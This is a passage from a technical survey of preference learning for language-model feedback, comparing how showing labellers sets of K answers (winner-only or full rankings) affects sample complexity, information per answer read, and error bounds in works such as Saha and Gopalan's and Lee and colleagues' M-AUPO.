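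For winner-only feedback, Saha and Gopalan prove that on some pools any learner needs a number of queries of order

$$\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

which doesn't contain K. For top-m rankings, the corresponding lower limit is smaller by a factor of m. They also give algorithms that reach both limits, apart from logarithmic factors. The simplest is Trace-the-Best:

1. Pick any answer as the champion and add K − 1 others.
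2. Show this set $2K\ln(2N/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ times and count how often each answer wins.
3. Look at the rounds that either the champion or the most frequent winner won. If the most frequent winner took more than 1/2 + ε/2 of them, make it the champion.
4. Put the champion in a set with K − 1 new answers, and repeat until every answer has had a turn.

With rankings, the learner divides the number of rounds in step 2 by m. The last place in a ranking follows from the others, so a full ranking of K answers counts as m = K − 1. For a pool of 30, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the algorithm's cost is:

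| K | Queries, winner only | Answers read | Queries, full ranking | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 329,000 | 658,000 | 329,000 | 658,000 |
| 6 | 204,000 | 1.2 million | 41,000 | 245,000 |
| 30 | 170,000 | 5.1 million | 5,900 | 176,000 |

When the labeller only names a winner, a larger K means fewer sets to show, but the learner has to show each set more times, because one answer among K similar ones wins only about 1/K of the time. The number of queries therefore falls by at most half, while the number of answers read rises almost eightfold. When the labeller gives a ranking, both numbers fall, though the number of answers read falls by less than a factor of four.

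Like Saha's regret bounds, these totals are far too high to use as a budget. With its constants included, the lower limit for winner-only feedback is only 96 queries here, far fewer than the algorithm uses.

Two other algorithms reduce the logarithm. Divide-and-Battle runs a knockout tournament in groups of K, which replaces ln(N/δ) with ln(K/δ). Halving-Battle discards the answers that fall below the median in each group. It matches the lower limit up to a constant, but only works if the labeller can be shown sets smaller than K.

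### Why the extra rivals cancel the gain

Testing ten answers at once doesn't teach more than testing two, and the proof of the lower limit shows why. Suppose that one of N answers is slightly better than the rest, which are all equal. For each rival, consider an alternative case in which that rival is slightly better than this answer. A reliable learner has to gather enough evidence to rule out all N − 1 alternatives.

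1. A response carries evidence about a rival only if the rival was in the shown set.
2. If it was, the evidence from one winner is at most about 256ε²/K. The rival's extra quality changes its chance of winning only slightly, and that chance was only about 1/K to begin with.
3. A set contains at most K rivals, so one query yields at most 256ε² in total, whatever K is.
4. Each rival requires evidence of at least ln(1/(2.4δ)). Dividing the total requirement by the yield per query gives the lower limit.

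A ranking adds more choices to the same query. In a set of ten nearly equal answers, the labeller makes the second choice from the remaining nine. A given rival is among them 90% of the time, and the evidence about it is then about 1/9 of the constant, compared with 1/10 for the first choice. On average, the second choice therefore yields 1/10 of the constant, the same as the first. This holds for every further choice, so a top-m ranking yields m times as much evidence as naming a winner.

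Saha and Gopalan also offer a rougher explanation, that the winner's name carries only about ln K units of information. This can't be the whole reason, because naming one of ten answers can convey up to 3.3 bits, against 1 bit for a pair, which would allow a threefold gain. That gain doesn't appear because, when the answers are nearly equal, almost all the variation in which answer wins is noise.

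### Counting the information in one response

We can quantify this using *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly a response depends on an unknown quantity. It is the average squared slope of the response's log-probability with respect to that quantity, and its inverse is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate.

Suppose that answer $i$ wins its set with probability $p_i$ under the Plackett–Luce model. If its reward rises slightly, the log-probability of the response changes with slope $1-p_i$ when it wins and $-p_i$ when it loses. The average square is

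$$p_i(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$$

For a pair, this is the slope of the logistic curve. If all K answers are equally good, each has $p_i = 1/K$, and the information summed over the answers is

$$K\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) = 1-\frac{1}{K}$$

A ranking is a choice among K answers, then among K − 1, and so on down to 2, so its information is the sum

$$\sum_{s=2}^{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big) = K-H_K, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$$

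For five answers that is 0.8 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.5 = 2.72.

| K | Winner, per query | Ranking, per query | Winner, per answer read | Ranking, per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7.07 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

Naming the winner of a set, however large, gives at most twice as much information as comparing a pair. Trace-the-Best can reduce its queries by the same factor. When the labeller names only the winner, the information per answer read falls steadily as the set grows. Ranking ten answers gives 14 times as much information as comparing a pair, or 2.8 times as much per answer read.

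A ranking can't give more than 1 unit of information per answer read. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) explain why in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. The Plackett–Luce model is equivalent to a labeller who forms an impression of each answer, equal to its reward plus random Gumbel noise, and sorts the answers by impression. Seeing the impressions themselves would give exactly 1 unit of information per answer, and a ranking of ten equally good answers keeps 71% of that.

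Hajek and colleagues study how to estimate every item's reward when many users each rank a few items. Their lower limit on the squared error contains the same factor, $1-H_K/K$. By this limit, estimating 30 rewards with a typical error of 0.1 takes at least about 5,600 pairs (11,200 answers read), 1,030 rankings of five (5,200 answers) or 400 rankings of ten (4,000 answers). Hajek and colleagues also prove that the number of answers read must be at least of order N, and that order N ln N is enough, if the sets are random and the rewards stay within a fixed range. The size of the sets affects only the constant.

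These figures assume equally good answers. If A, B and C instead have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a ranking gives 0.84 units of information rather than 1.17, and naming the winner gives 0.49 rather than 0.67. Adding a very bad answer to a pair gives the labeller more to read and reveals almost nothing new about the rewards, although Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that it could still be useful for training with DPO.

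### Turning a set into pairs

A learner that kept a separate record for every possible set of five from a pool of 30 would need 142,506 records. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms keep 435, one for each pair. They can do so because of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which follows directly from the Plackett–Luce formula. Every answer's chance of winning a given set has the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio between two answers:

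$$\frac{P(A \text{ wins } S)}{P(B \text{ wins } S)} = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(B)}} \quad\text{for every set } S \text{ that contains both}$$

So in the rounds that either A or B wins, A wins with the same probability as in a duel with B. When C is added to the set, A wins 66.5% of the time and B 24.5%, and 66.5/(66.5 + 24.5) is 73%, A's win rate against B alone.

Saha and Gopalan's proof uses this to show that the learner can treat its record of A against B as an ordinary series of duels. Suppose a row of coins is tossed in advance, each landing on A with probability 0.73 and on B otherwise. Each time A or B wins a set containing both, the next coin is turned over to decide which of them won. This procedure produces responses with exactly the right probabilities, even if the other answers in the set keep changing and the learner chooses them after looking at earlier responses.

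If A or B wins $v$ rounds, the chance of overestimating A's win rate against B by η or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$. For η = 0.1 and a chance of 5%, $v$ has to be about 150. In a set of ten equal answers, A or B wins one round in five, so collecting 150 such rounds takes about 750 queries. With full rankings, every query compares A with B, so 150 queries are enough.

Rank-breaking applies the same rule at every place in a full ranking, but some other ways of splitting a ranking into pairs bias the estimated win rates. If the learner keeps only neighbouring pairs, the ranking A, C, B yields "A beats C" and "C beats B" but no comparison of A with B. C lands between them in 24% of the rankings that put A ahead of B, but in only 11% of those that put B ahead. Dropping these cases removes a larger share of A's wins than of B's, so the estimated rate at which A beats B settles at 70% instead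 of 73%, however much data the learner collects.

All of this is a property of the model. Whether real labellers behave this way is a separate question.

### Ten pairs from one ranking are not ten duels

The pairwise results from one ranking are not independent, because some follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A must also rank above C. Separate duels between each pair of three answers have eight possible outcomes, but there are only six possible rankings. With five answers, the ten duels have 1,024 possible outcomes, but there are only 120 rankings.

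In the information calculation, a duel between equally good answers carries 0.5 units and a ranking of five carries 2.72, so the ranking is worth about 5.4 duels, though it contains 10 pairs. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs and is worth about 14 duels.

Hajek and colleagues show how to get truly independent pairs by using each answer in only one pair, which gives two pairs from a ranking of five and five from a ranking of ten. But each pair carries 0.25 units per answer, the same as an ordinary duel, so the labeller's extra work in ordering the whole set is wasted. They prove that this method is also within a logarithmic factor of optimal, but that guarantee is loose enough to hold despite a loss of up to a factor of four.

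Using all the pairs loses much less. For equally good answers, a learner that fits the Bradley–Terry model to every pair needs about 9% more rankings than one that fits the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking when K = 5, and 15% more when K = 10, and the increase never exceeds a third. But if the learner treats the pairs as independent, its margins of error are too narrow, because it underestimates the variance of its estimates by a factor of (K + 1)/3, which is 2 for sets of five and 3.7 for sets of ten. This matters for any selection rule that uses those margins to decide what to show next. Saha and Gopalan avoid the problem by checking each pair's record separately and requiring all the records to be accurate at once, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

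Another argument for using the whole ranking comes from Xu and Kankanhalli, whose work *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites. They found that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both become fragile when preferences are nearly certain. For example, if A beats both B and C 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model rates B and C as equal. If A's win rate against B is instead 99.9%, the model predicts that C beats B 91% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the Plackett–Luce model for longer lists is strictly less sensitive than Bradley–Terry to such small changes. However, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also reports that Lee and colleagues got better results in practice, with less computation, from rank-breaking than from fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly.

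### When one answer stands out

The limit for winner-only feedback comes from the hardest pools, in which the answers are nearly equal. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, work out what happens in easier ones. Give each answer a weight of $e^{r}$, scaled so that the best answer has a weight of 1. Leaving out logarithms, the number of queries their algorithm needs to find the best answer is then proportional to

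$$\frac{\Theta}{K}\sum_{i\neq \text{best}}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $\Theta$ is the sum of the K largest weights and $\Delta_i$ is how far answer $i$'s weight falls short of 1.

Take a pool of 30 in which every answer except the best has a weight of 0.01, so its reward is 4.6 lower than the best answer's. The formula gives about 15 for pairs and 3 for sets of ten. The best answer wins 92% of the time even against nine rivals, so one choice by the labeller is evidence against all nine. If the other answers have a weight of 0.99 instead, the formula gives about 290,000 for both pairs and sets of ten.

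Larger sets therefore save queries on comparisons that already needed few. They could speed up the first rounds on a pool of answers from thirty very different models, when the learner is eliminating bad answers. They would help little once only strong answers remain, or if a single model wrote the whole pool.

### Results that seem to disagree

Other work on larger sets reaches different conclusions about K, mostly because it assumes a different response from the labeller or gives the learner a different goal.

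Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, study regret, averaging the loss over the answers shown. The learner can show up to K answers, and only showing the best answer by itself adds no regret. Regret grows as N ln T with winner-only feedback and as (N/m) ln T with top-m rankings. Again, K does not affect either rate. Their algorithm matches the lower bound by showing either m + 1 answers or a single one. The information calculation suggests why so few are enough. A labeller who ranks the top four out of five answers gives 2.72 units of information, and one who ranks the top four out of ten gives 3.52. Even a much larger set could not raise this above 4.

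The same paper also has a result that improves with K. Here the learner must always show exactly K answers, receives a full ranking and aims to show the K best. Regret grows as (N − K)/K times ln T, divided by the gap between the K-th best answer and the next one. For a pool of 30, (N − K)/K is 14 for pairs and 2 for sets of ten. Part of that improvement comes from the rankings and part from an easier goal, since a learner that shows ten answers has fewer to rule out than one that shows two. The gap also changes with K, so regret need not fall in proportion to (N − K)/K.

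*Multi-dueling bandits* assume much richer feedback. *Dueling Bandits* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) studies a version in which the learner shows up to K options and sees a separate, independent result for every pair. With 10 options, that is 45 results per query. If three options are equally good, their results will form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) a quarter of the time, which can't happen in a ranking. The setting suits search engines, where a method called multileaving merges the results of several ranking algorithms into one list and reads users' clicks as comparisons between the algorithms. Du and colleagues also suggest clinical trials, in which a clinician ranks patients' recovery and the learner splits the ranking into pairs. Those pairs wouldn't be independent, so the theorem wouldn't strictly apply.

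Their algorithm, MultiRUCB, keeps a list of the options that could still be the best:

1. If the list fits into one set, show all of it.
2. If it is too long, show K options from it. Once the list has at some point shrunk to a single favourite, include that favourite half the time, for as long as it stays a candidate.
3. If only one option remains, show it alone.

Regret is again the average loss over the options shown. In the main term of the bound, the only factor that depends on K is (K + 1)/(K − 1). It is 3 for pairs, 1.5 for K = 5 and 1.22 for K = 10, and it always stays above 1. Going from pairs to K = 10 therefore gives 45 times as many results per query but improves the bound only about 2.5 times. The factor equals 1 + 2/(K − 1). The 2/(K − 1) part comes from rounds in which there are too many candidates to show at once, and it shrinks as K grows. The 1 comes mostly from rounds in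 which all the remaining candidates already fit into the set, where a larger K makes no difference.

| Work | What the labeller reveals | Goal | Effect of a larger K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gopalan, *PAC Battling Bandits* | winner | one near-best answer | at most a constant factor |
| the same | top m | one near-best answer | none for fixed m, but allows a larger m |
| Saha and Gopalan, *From PAC to Instance-Optimal* | winner | the best answer | up to K times fewer queries if one answer stands out |
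| Saha and Gopalan, *Combinatorial Bandits* | top m | low regret against the best answer | none for fixed m |
| the same | full ranking | low regret against the K best answers | regret falls roughly as 1/K |
| Du and colleagues | independent result for every pair | low regret against the best option | main factor falls from 3 towards 1 |

Changing the goal can make a learnable problem unlearnable. In *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (2026), the learner sees the reward of the shown set as a whole and which answer won. It can learn from this feedback to choose sets with a high reward. If the goal is instead a high expected reward for the winner, the same feedback leads to regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round never shrinks to zero. Letting the learner see the winner's own reward helps, but the regret is then exponential in the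 size of the set.

### Recovering the whole order

Winner-only feedback is most suited to finding the best answer. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) instead studies a learner that has to rank all K answers correctly, except that it may swap two whose rewards differ by less than ε. The learner shows the same K answers in every round. The labeller sorts them by noisy impressions, as in the Plackett–Luce model, but the noise can come from a broad family of distributions, including the Gaussian and the logistic, as long as its variance is at most V.

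When ε is small, the number of queries needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{V}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta \;\text{ with full rankings}, \qquad \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta \;\text{ with winners only}$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that the least likely winner comes first. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The result for full rankings agrees with Saha and Gopalan's, since N/(Kε²) is simply 1/ε² when the shown set is the whole pool.

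Learning from winners alone takes $1/P_{\min}$ times as many queries as learning from full rankings, and this multiple is at least K because $P_{\min}$ is at most 1/K. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, C wins 9% of the time and the multiple is 11. Adding an answer with a reward of −3 raises it to more than 200. Under rank-breaking, a winner gives information about the order of two answers only if it is one of them. Bad answers rarely win, so the order of two bad answers takes many queries to learn.

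Alovisetti and colleagues point out that Saha and Gopalan had earlier shown that ranking K answers from winners alone takes far fewer labels, on the order of K/ε². The two results define a mistake differently. Saha and Gopalan use the difference in weights, which are tiny for bad answers. If the best answer has a reward of 2, answers with rewards of −2 and −3 have scaled weights of 0.018 and 0.007. With ε = 0.05, swapping those two answers would not count as a mistake under this definition, though a labeller would prefer the better one 73% of the time.

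The more lenient definition makes sense for a developer who only wants the best answer. A developer who wants to pair the best answer with the worst, as Melikidze and colleagues' most successful rules try to do, also needs to know which answers are worst, and asking labellers only for winners is an inefficient way to find out.

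## Choosing which several answers to show

The Plackett–Luce model implies that longer rankings give more information, so a learner should do better when the labeller ranks more answers. But for linear rewards, the first guarantees for learning from rankings allowed an error that grew with K. Lee and colleagues proved what they believe is the first error bound that shrinks as K grows. It applies to M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization), their rule for choosing which answers to show.

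### Why the earlier bounds got worse with K

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a learner that has to work with a fixed dataset. Each record holds a prompt, K answers from existing models and a labeller's ranking of them. With n records, their bounds on the error in the estimated weights are, leaving out constants,

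$$K^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\text{ from whole rankings}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\text{ from the pairs that the rankings imply}$$

The suboptimality gap has the same factors. According to the first formula, moving from pairs to sets of eight multiplies the error by 16, so the learner would need 256 times as many rankings to reach the same error.

Ranking more answers can't really make learning worse, because a learner that receives a ranking of eight answers could ignore six and still have an ordinary duel between the other two. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, fitting whole rankings is more accurate than fitting pairs, even though the bound for rankings is worse. They call the bound's dependence on K "likely to be loose" but don't pursue it, because they assume that people can rank only a few answers.

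Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, reuse a step from Zhu and colleagues that seems to cause much of the trouble. The proof needs a lower limit on the information in a ranking. To get it, they add up the contributions of all K(K−1)/2 pairs and divide by 2K(K−1), so a ranking of any length counts for only as much as one duel between typical members of the set. If the answers are equally good, a ranking of eight actually carries as much information as 10.6 duels. The noise in the estimate still comes from the whole ranking, so it can grow with K while the counted information that should offset it stays the same.

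Thekumparampil and colleagues build on a theorem by Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in which every prompt comes with exactly K answers and the learner chooses which prompts to have ranked. The theorem's error bound grows as K³, but it applies to the square root of the total squared error over all the pairs in a list, and longer lists have more pairs. For a typical pair, the bound grows as K². Thekumparampil and colleagues let the learner choose K answers from a larger pool of N, and their bound also grows as K² for a typical pair. (Lee and colleagues list both results as K³.) In the experiments by Thekumparampil and colleagues, rankings of more answers gave better results.

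### Choosing all the sets in advance

Thekumparampil and colleagues choose the sets before any labeller sees one. Their method, DopeWolfe, comes from *optimal design*, the branch of statistics that deals with which measurements to take. Write $z_{ab}$ for the difference between the feature lists of answers a and b. The method looks for probabilities $\pi(S)$ of showing each set S that maximise

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_S \pi(S)\sum_{\{a,b\}\subset S} z_{ab}z_{ab}^\top\Big)$$

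A larger value of this determinant means a smaller region in which the true weights could lie. A classic theorem shows that the design that maximises the determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty about any difference.

The hard part is the number of sets. A pool of 100 answers contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. The Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm, would work like this:

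1. Start with some probabilities over the sets.
2. For each set, add up the squared uncertainties of all its pairs under the current design.
3. Move some probability to the set with the largest total, choosing the amount that increases the determinant most.
4. Repeat until the determinant stops improving.

Step 2 is impossible with 17 trillion sets, so DopeWolfe looks at a random sample in each iteration, up to 100,000 sets in the experiments. It also calculates each pair's uncertainty only once. A pool of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and the total for a set of ten is the sum of 45 of those uncertainties. Each iteration adds at most one new set to the design, so the labellers rank relatively few different sets.

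Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that DopeWolfe reaches the best design, but their upper bound on the number of steps grows with the ratio of all sets to sampled sets, which is 173 million in this example. The bound is pessimistic because they assume that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best set. They saw no such slowdown in practice, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

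Because the design is complete before labelling starts, the learner can't use early rankings to choose later sets. The design also doesn't account for the shape of the logistic curve, so a comparison between an excellent answer and a terrible one counts as much as a comparison between two good ones if their features differ by the same amount.

### How M-AUPO builds a set

M-AUPO uses what it has learned so far to choose a new set in every round. It has two versions, one that learns from whole rankings and one that uses rank-breaking.

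The learner keeps an estimate of the weights and a matrix $H$ that records how far past queries have explored each direction:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs } \{a,b\}} p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\, z_{ab}z_{ab}^\top$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the estimated chance that a beats b, and λ is a constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The matrix is like the one in Saha's most-uncertain-pair rule, except that each pair is weighted by the slope of the logistic curve, so a pair adds little when $p_{ab}$ is close to 0 or 1.

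The *value* of a new pair is its squared uncertainty multiplied by the same slope, $v_{ab} = p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\,z_{ab}^\top H^{-1}z_{ab}$. The score of a set is the sum of its pairs' values divided by the number of answers:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,b\}\subset S} v_{ab}$$

Each round then goes as follows:

1. A prompt arrives. Calculate the value of every pair in the pool, and start the set with the pair that has the highest value.
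2. For every other answer, calculate what the score would be if the answer joined the set.
3. Add the answer that gives the highest score, unless the score would fall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has K answers or every possible addition would lower the score.
5. Ask the labeller to rank the set, then update the weights and $H$.

After the last round, the policy gives each prompt the answer with the highest estimated reward.

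Because the sum is divided by the number of answers, a new answer can join the set in step 3 if the values of its pairs with the answers already there add up to at least the current score.

In this example, the pool has four answers, each described by two features. The learner has a precise estimate of the first feature's weight and an imprecise estimate of the second's, so $H$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimated weights are 3 for the first and 0 for the second.

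| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Answers 1 and 2 differ by 2 on the second feature, so their squared uncertainty is 4/4 = 1. Their estimated rewards are equal, so the slope is 0.25 and the pair's value is 0.25, the highest in the pool. The set starts with these two answers, which give it a score of 0.125.

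Answer 4 has a value of 0.0025 with answer 1 and 0.2025 with answer 2. Their sum, 0.205, is more than 0.125, so answer 4 joins the set and the score rises to 0.152. Answer 3's values with the three answers in the set add up to only 0.031, because the learner already predicts that answer 3 will beat them easily. Answer 3 is therefore left out, and the labeller sees three answers even if K is 4.

In the example, M-AUPO leaves out the answer with the highest estimated reward. Like InfoMax, it uses estimated quality only through the slope, and it has no filter to remove answers that can't be the best. This suits a learner judged only on its final policy, but Melikidze and colleagues got poor results with InfoMax, which is a reason for caution if the rankings are meant for DPO.

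Second, answer 4 is nearly a copy of answer 1, but it enters the set because it differs from answer 2. If all the answers in the pool looked equally good, adding an answer could never lower the rank-breaking score, so the set would always grow to K answers. The Plackett–Luce model is also least plausible for near-copies.

### Learning from whole rankings

The other version treats a ranking as a series of choices. At each choice it measures how widely the features of the remaining answers are spread, giving more weight to likely winners. The score is the sum of these spreads, again divided by the number of answers. Because the ranking isn't known in advance, the learner averages the score over the rankings it predicts. Lee and colleagues approximate this average by sampling five rankings.

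The two versions can choose different sets. With whole rankings, adding answer 4 to answers 1 and 2 lowers the score from 0.125 to 0.118, so the labeller would see only the pair. Rank-breaking gives the set of three a higher score because it counts all three pairs in full, although three pairs from one ranking carry less information than three duels.

Both versions update the weights with online mirror descent, which takes one small step for each piece of evidence. Each step moves the weights in the direction that makes the labeller's choice more likely, moving them less in directions that are well explored according to $H$. A full ranking of eight answers gives eight steps in the whole-ranking version (the last changes nothing, since only one answer is left) and 28 in the rank-breaking version. The computation per round doesn't grow with the number of past rounds, whereas refitting a model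 to all the data would take longer every time.

In simulations with a pool of 100 answers, M-AUPO always showed the maximum number allowed, K, when K was 10 or less, but showed only about 20 on average when K was 30.

### The bound and its proof

For whole rankings, Lee and colleagues prove that after T rounds the suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}} \;+\; \frac{d^2K^4e^{6B}}{T}$$

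leaving out logarithms and powers of B. $S_t$ is the set in round t, and B is the largest length that the list of true weights can have, so rewards lie between −B and B. If every set has K answers, the first term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$. The second term shrinks faster as T grows, so the first one eventually dominates.

The proof of the first term goes roughly like this:

1. The final policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. It can therefore trail the best answer by no more than the error in the estimated difference between the two.
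2. That error is at most about √d times the uncertainty of the pair. Uncertainty never rises as data comes in, so the final uncertainty is no higher than the uncertainty in any earlier round.
3. During training, the learner doesn't know which pair will matter. But the set starts with the highest-scoring pair in the pool, and no addition lowers the score. The set's score is therefore at least as high as the score of the pair that matters.
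4. A set's total information is its score times the number of answers in it. As in Saha's proof, the totals over T rounds add up to about d at most, ignoring logarithms. With K answers per set, the average score is at most d/(KT).
5. The score is a squared uncertainty, so the pair that matters has an uncertainty of about √(d/(KT)). Multiplying by the √d from step 2 gives $d/\sqrt{KT}$.

Finding the highest-scoring set is NP-hard in general, but adding answers one at a time is good enough. As step 3 shows, the proof only needs a set that scores at least as well as the best pair.

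Zhu and colleagues show how much depends on choosing the data. They construct a case with four answers in which a learner that has a fixed dataset and always picks the answer with the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset is. They address this by rating each policy by the lowest value that still fits the data. M-AUPO doesn't need to do this because it can collect labels on whatever the data don't yet cover.

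### Getting rid of the exponential constant

Many earlier bounds contain the factor 1/κ, which grows exponentially as B increases. Lee and colleagues remove this factor from the leading term without changing the algorithm. In the analysis, they separate out the "warm-up" rounds, in which the learner is still very uncertain about some pair of answers to the current prompt.

In a warm-up round, the analysis assumes the worst possible loss. Each such round teaches the learner a lot, so their number grows only logarithmically with T. In all other rounds, the learner knows every difference in reward well enough that the reward of the policy's answer is at most 1 below that of the best answer. The logistic curve is still steep within that range, so a fixed constant replaces the exponential factor.

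The exponential factor moves into the second term, which can remain the larger term for many rounds. With five features and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes the second only after about 2 billion rounds for K = 2 and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for K = 8. Until then, the bound gets worse as K grows, as the older bounds do. Lee and colleagues' simulations used five features and ran for 200 rounds, so the theorem can't account for the improvement they measured at larger K.

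### A doubtful step in the rank-breaking version

For rank-breaking, Lee and colleagues prove a bound with the same first term but no K⁴ in the second. They conclude that breaking rankings into pairs may be more efficient and more stable than learning from whole rankings.

One step in the proof looks doubtful. Lee and colleagues take the learner's margin of error, the √d in step 2 above, from an earlier theorem about single choices, and they apply that theorem to every pair in turn. This is sound for whole rankings, because each choice in a ranking is a new random draw from the answers that remain. But pairs from the same ranking aren't new draws, because the results of some follow from the results of others.

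If the answers are equally good, treating the pairs as independent understates the variance by a factor of (K+1)/3, so the margin of error should be wider by the square root of that factor, about 1.7 for K = 8. This correction grows as √K, the same rate as the theorem's gain from larger sets, so the corrected first term would be about $d/\sqrt{T}$ for any K.

Rank-breaking may still gain from larger sets. The proof assumes only that the set scores at least as well as its best pair, but the set usually scores much better. If all the pairs in a set of eight are as valuable as the best pair, the set's score is seven times as high. Rank-breaking also did better than whole rankings in the simulations, but the whole-ranking theorem is safer to rely on.

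### What the saving amounts to

Suppose that there are 32 features and the developer wants a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the second term, the upper bound gives d²/(K × 0.1²) rankings:

| K | Rankings | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51,200 | 102,400 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 102,400 |

With sets of eight, labellers make a quarter as many rankings as with pairs, but they read the same number of answers. The bound depends only on the product of the set size K and the number of rankings T, so it doesn't guarantee that larger sets reduce the number of answers read.

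The bound also leaves out the work of ranking answers. Ranking two answers takes one comparison, while ranking eight can take 16. Lee and colleagues assume that the labeller ranks eight answers as reliably as two, and that the labeller's choices follow the Plackett–Luce model at every place in the ranking.

The rewards must also stay the same from round to round. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, let the rewards change arbitrarily. The learner proposes several options in each round, sees a Plackett–Luce ranking based on that round's rewards, and tries to do as well as the best single option in hindsight. They prove that its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only two options.

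A small example suggests why. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2 in nine rounds out of ten and worse by 2 in the tenth. A wins 50.7% of the comparisons, but B has the higher total reward. A learner that sees only rankings can't distinguish this from a case where A is always slightly better. This problem doesn't arise with fixed rewards, because the size of the difference can then be worked out from the win rate.

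### Choosing the prompt, and showing answers to users

Lee and colleagues adapt M-AUPO to two other situations. In the first, the learner can also choose the prompt, so it builds a set of answers for every available prompt and shows the set with the highest score. The bound stays the same but now covers the worst prompt, the measure Das and colleagues use, instead of the average one.

The second version is meant to keep regret low during learning. The set starts with the answer that has the highest estimated reward, and the score counts only pairs that include this favourite. The first challenger is the answer whose comparison with the favourite is most valuable. A second challenger joins only if its comparison with the favourite is at least half as valuable as the first challenger's. Regret grows as $d\sqrt{T/K}$ when every set has K answers.

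This regret depends only on the best answer in the set, so it is a form of weak regret. If a user reads one excellent reply and four poor ones, the learner incurs no regret. That may be reasonable for image generators, where the user picks one picture and ignores the rest, but it is less so for chatbots, where the user has to read every reply to find the good one.

### The factor of √K between the bounds

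Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound. In some cases, no algorithm that shows up to K answers per round can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. In their example, answers can have any feature vector of length 1, and the true weights are all the same size but can be positive or negative. The weights are so small that T rankings can't reliably reveal their signs, and a learner that guesses many signs wrongly picks a noticeably worse answer.

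The upper bound shrinks as 1/√K and the lower bound as 1/K, so they differ by a factor of √K, or about 2.8 for K = 8. Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that the bounds match "up to a K factor", but later that the lower bound matches the upper one when every set has K answers. In the abstract they call the bounds "near-matching", which is the fairest description.

| Work | Who chooses the shown set | How the bound on the error changes with K |
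|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, whole rankings | nobody, the data are fixed | grows as K² |
| Zhu and colleagues, pairs | nobody, the data are fixed | doesn't change |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | learner chooses the prompt | grows as K³ (K² for a typical pair) |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | learner, before labelling | grows as K² for a typical pair |
| Lee and colleagues, upper bound | learner, in every round | shrinks as 1/√K |
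| Lee and colleagues, lower bound | any learner | shrinks as 1/K |

No later work seems to have closed the gap. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, still cites the upper bound as the theoretical argument for longer rankings, provided the learner selects informative sets.

A heuristic argument suggests that the upper bound has the right dependence on K. Hajek and colleagues' argument from noisy impressions implies that a ranking carries at most 1 unit of information per answer read. If the feature lists have length 1, T rankings of K answers therefore carry at most KT units about all d weights together, or KT/d per weight. That leaves an error of about √(d/(KT)) in each weight, and combining the errors of all d weights gives the upper bound, $d/\sqrt{KT}$. The lower bound would be achievable only if the information in a ranking grew as K².

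One step in the lower bound's proof fits this explanation. Lee and colleagues show that the strength with which one ranking can favour one set of weights over another is at most K/2 times a sum over the answers shown. The sum also grows with K, so their limit grows as K². The extra K appears because they count every answer in full in each of the ranking's K choices. In a choice among ten nearly equal answers, each should count for only about a tenth. The argument from noisy impressions gives a limit of about half the sum. If the rest of the proof carries over, the lower bound rises to $d/\sqrt{KT}$ and the gap closes.

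In that case, showing more answers at once would keep reducing the number of rankings needed, but the number of answers read would soon level off. A pair of equally good answers already gives a quarter of the most information that any ranking can give per answer read, so larger sets could cut labellers' reading by at most about three quarters compared with pairs.

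## Experiments that vary the number of answers shown

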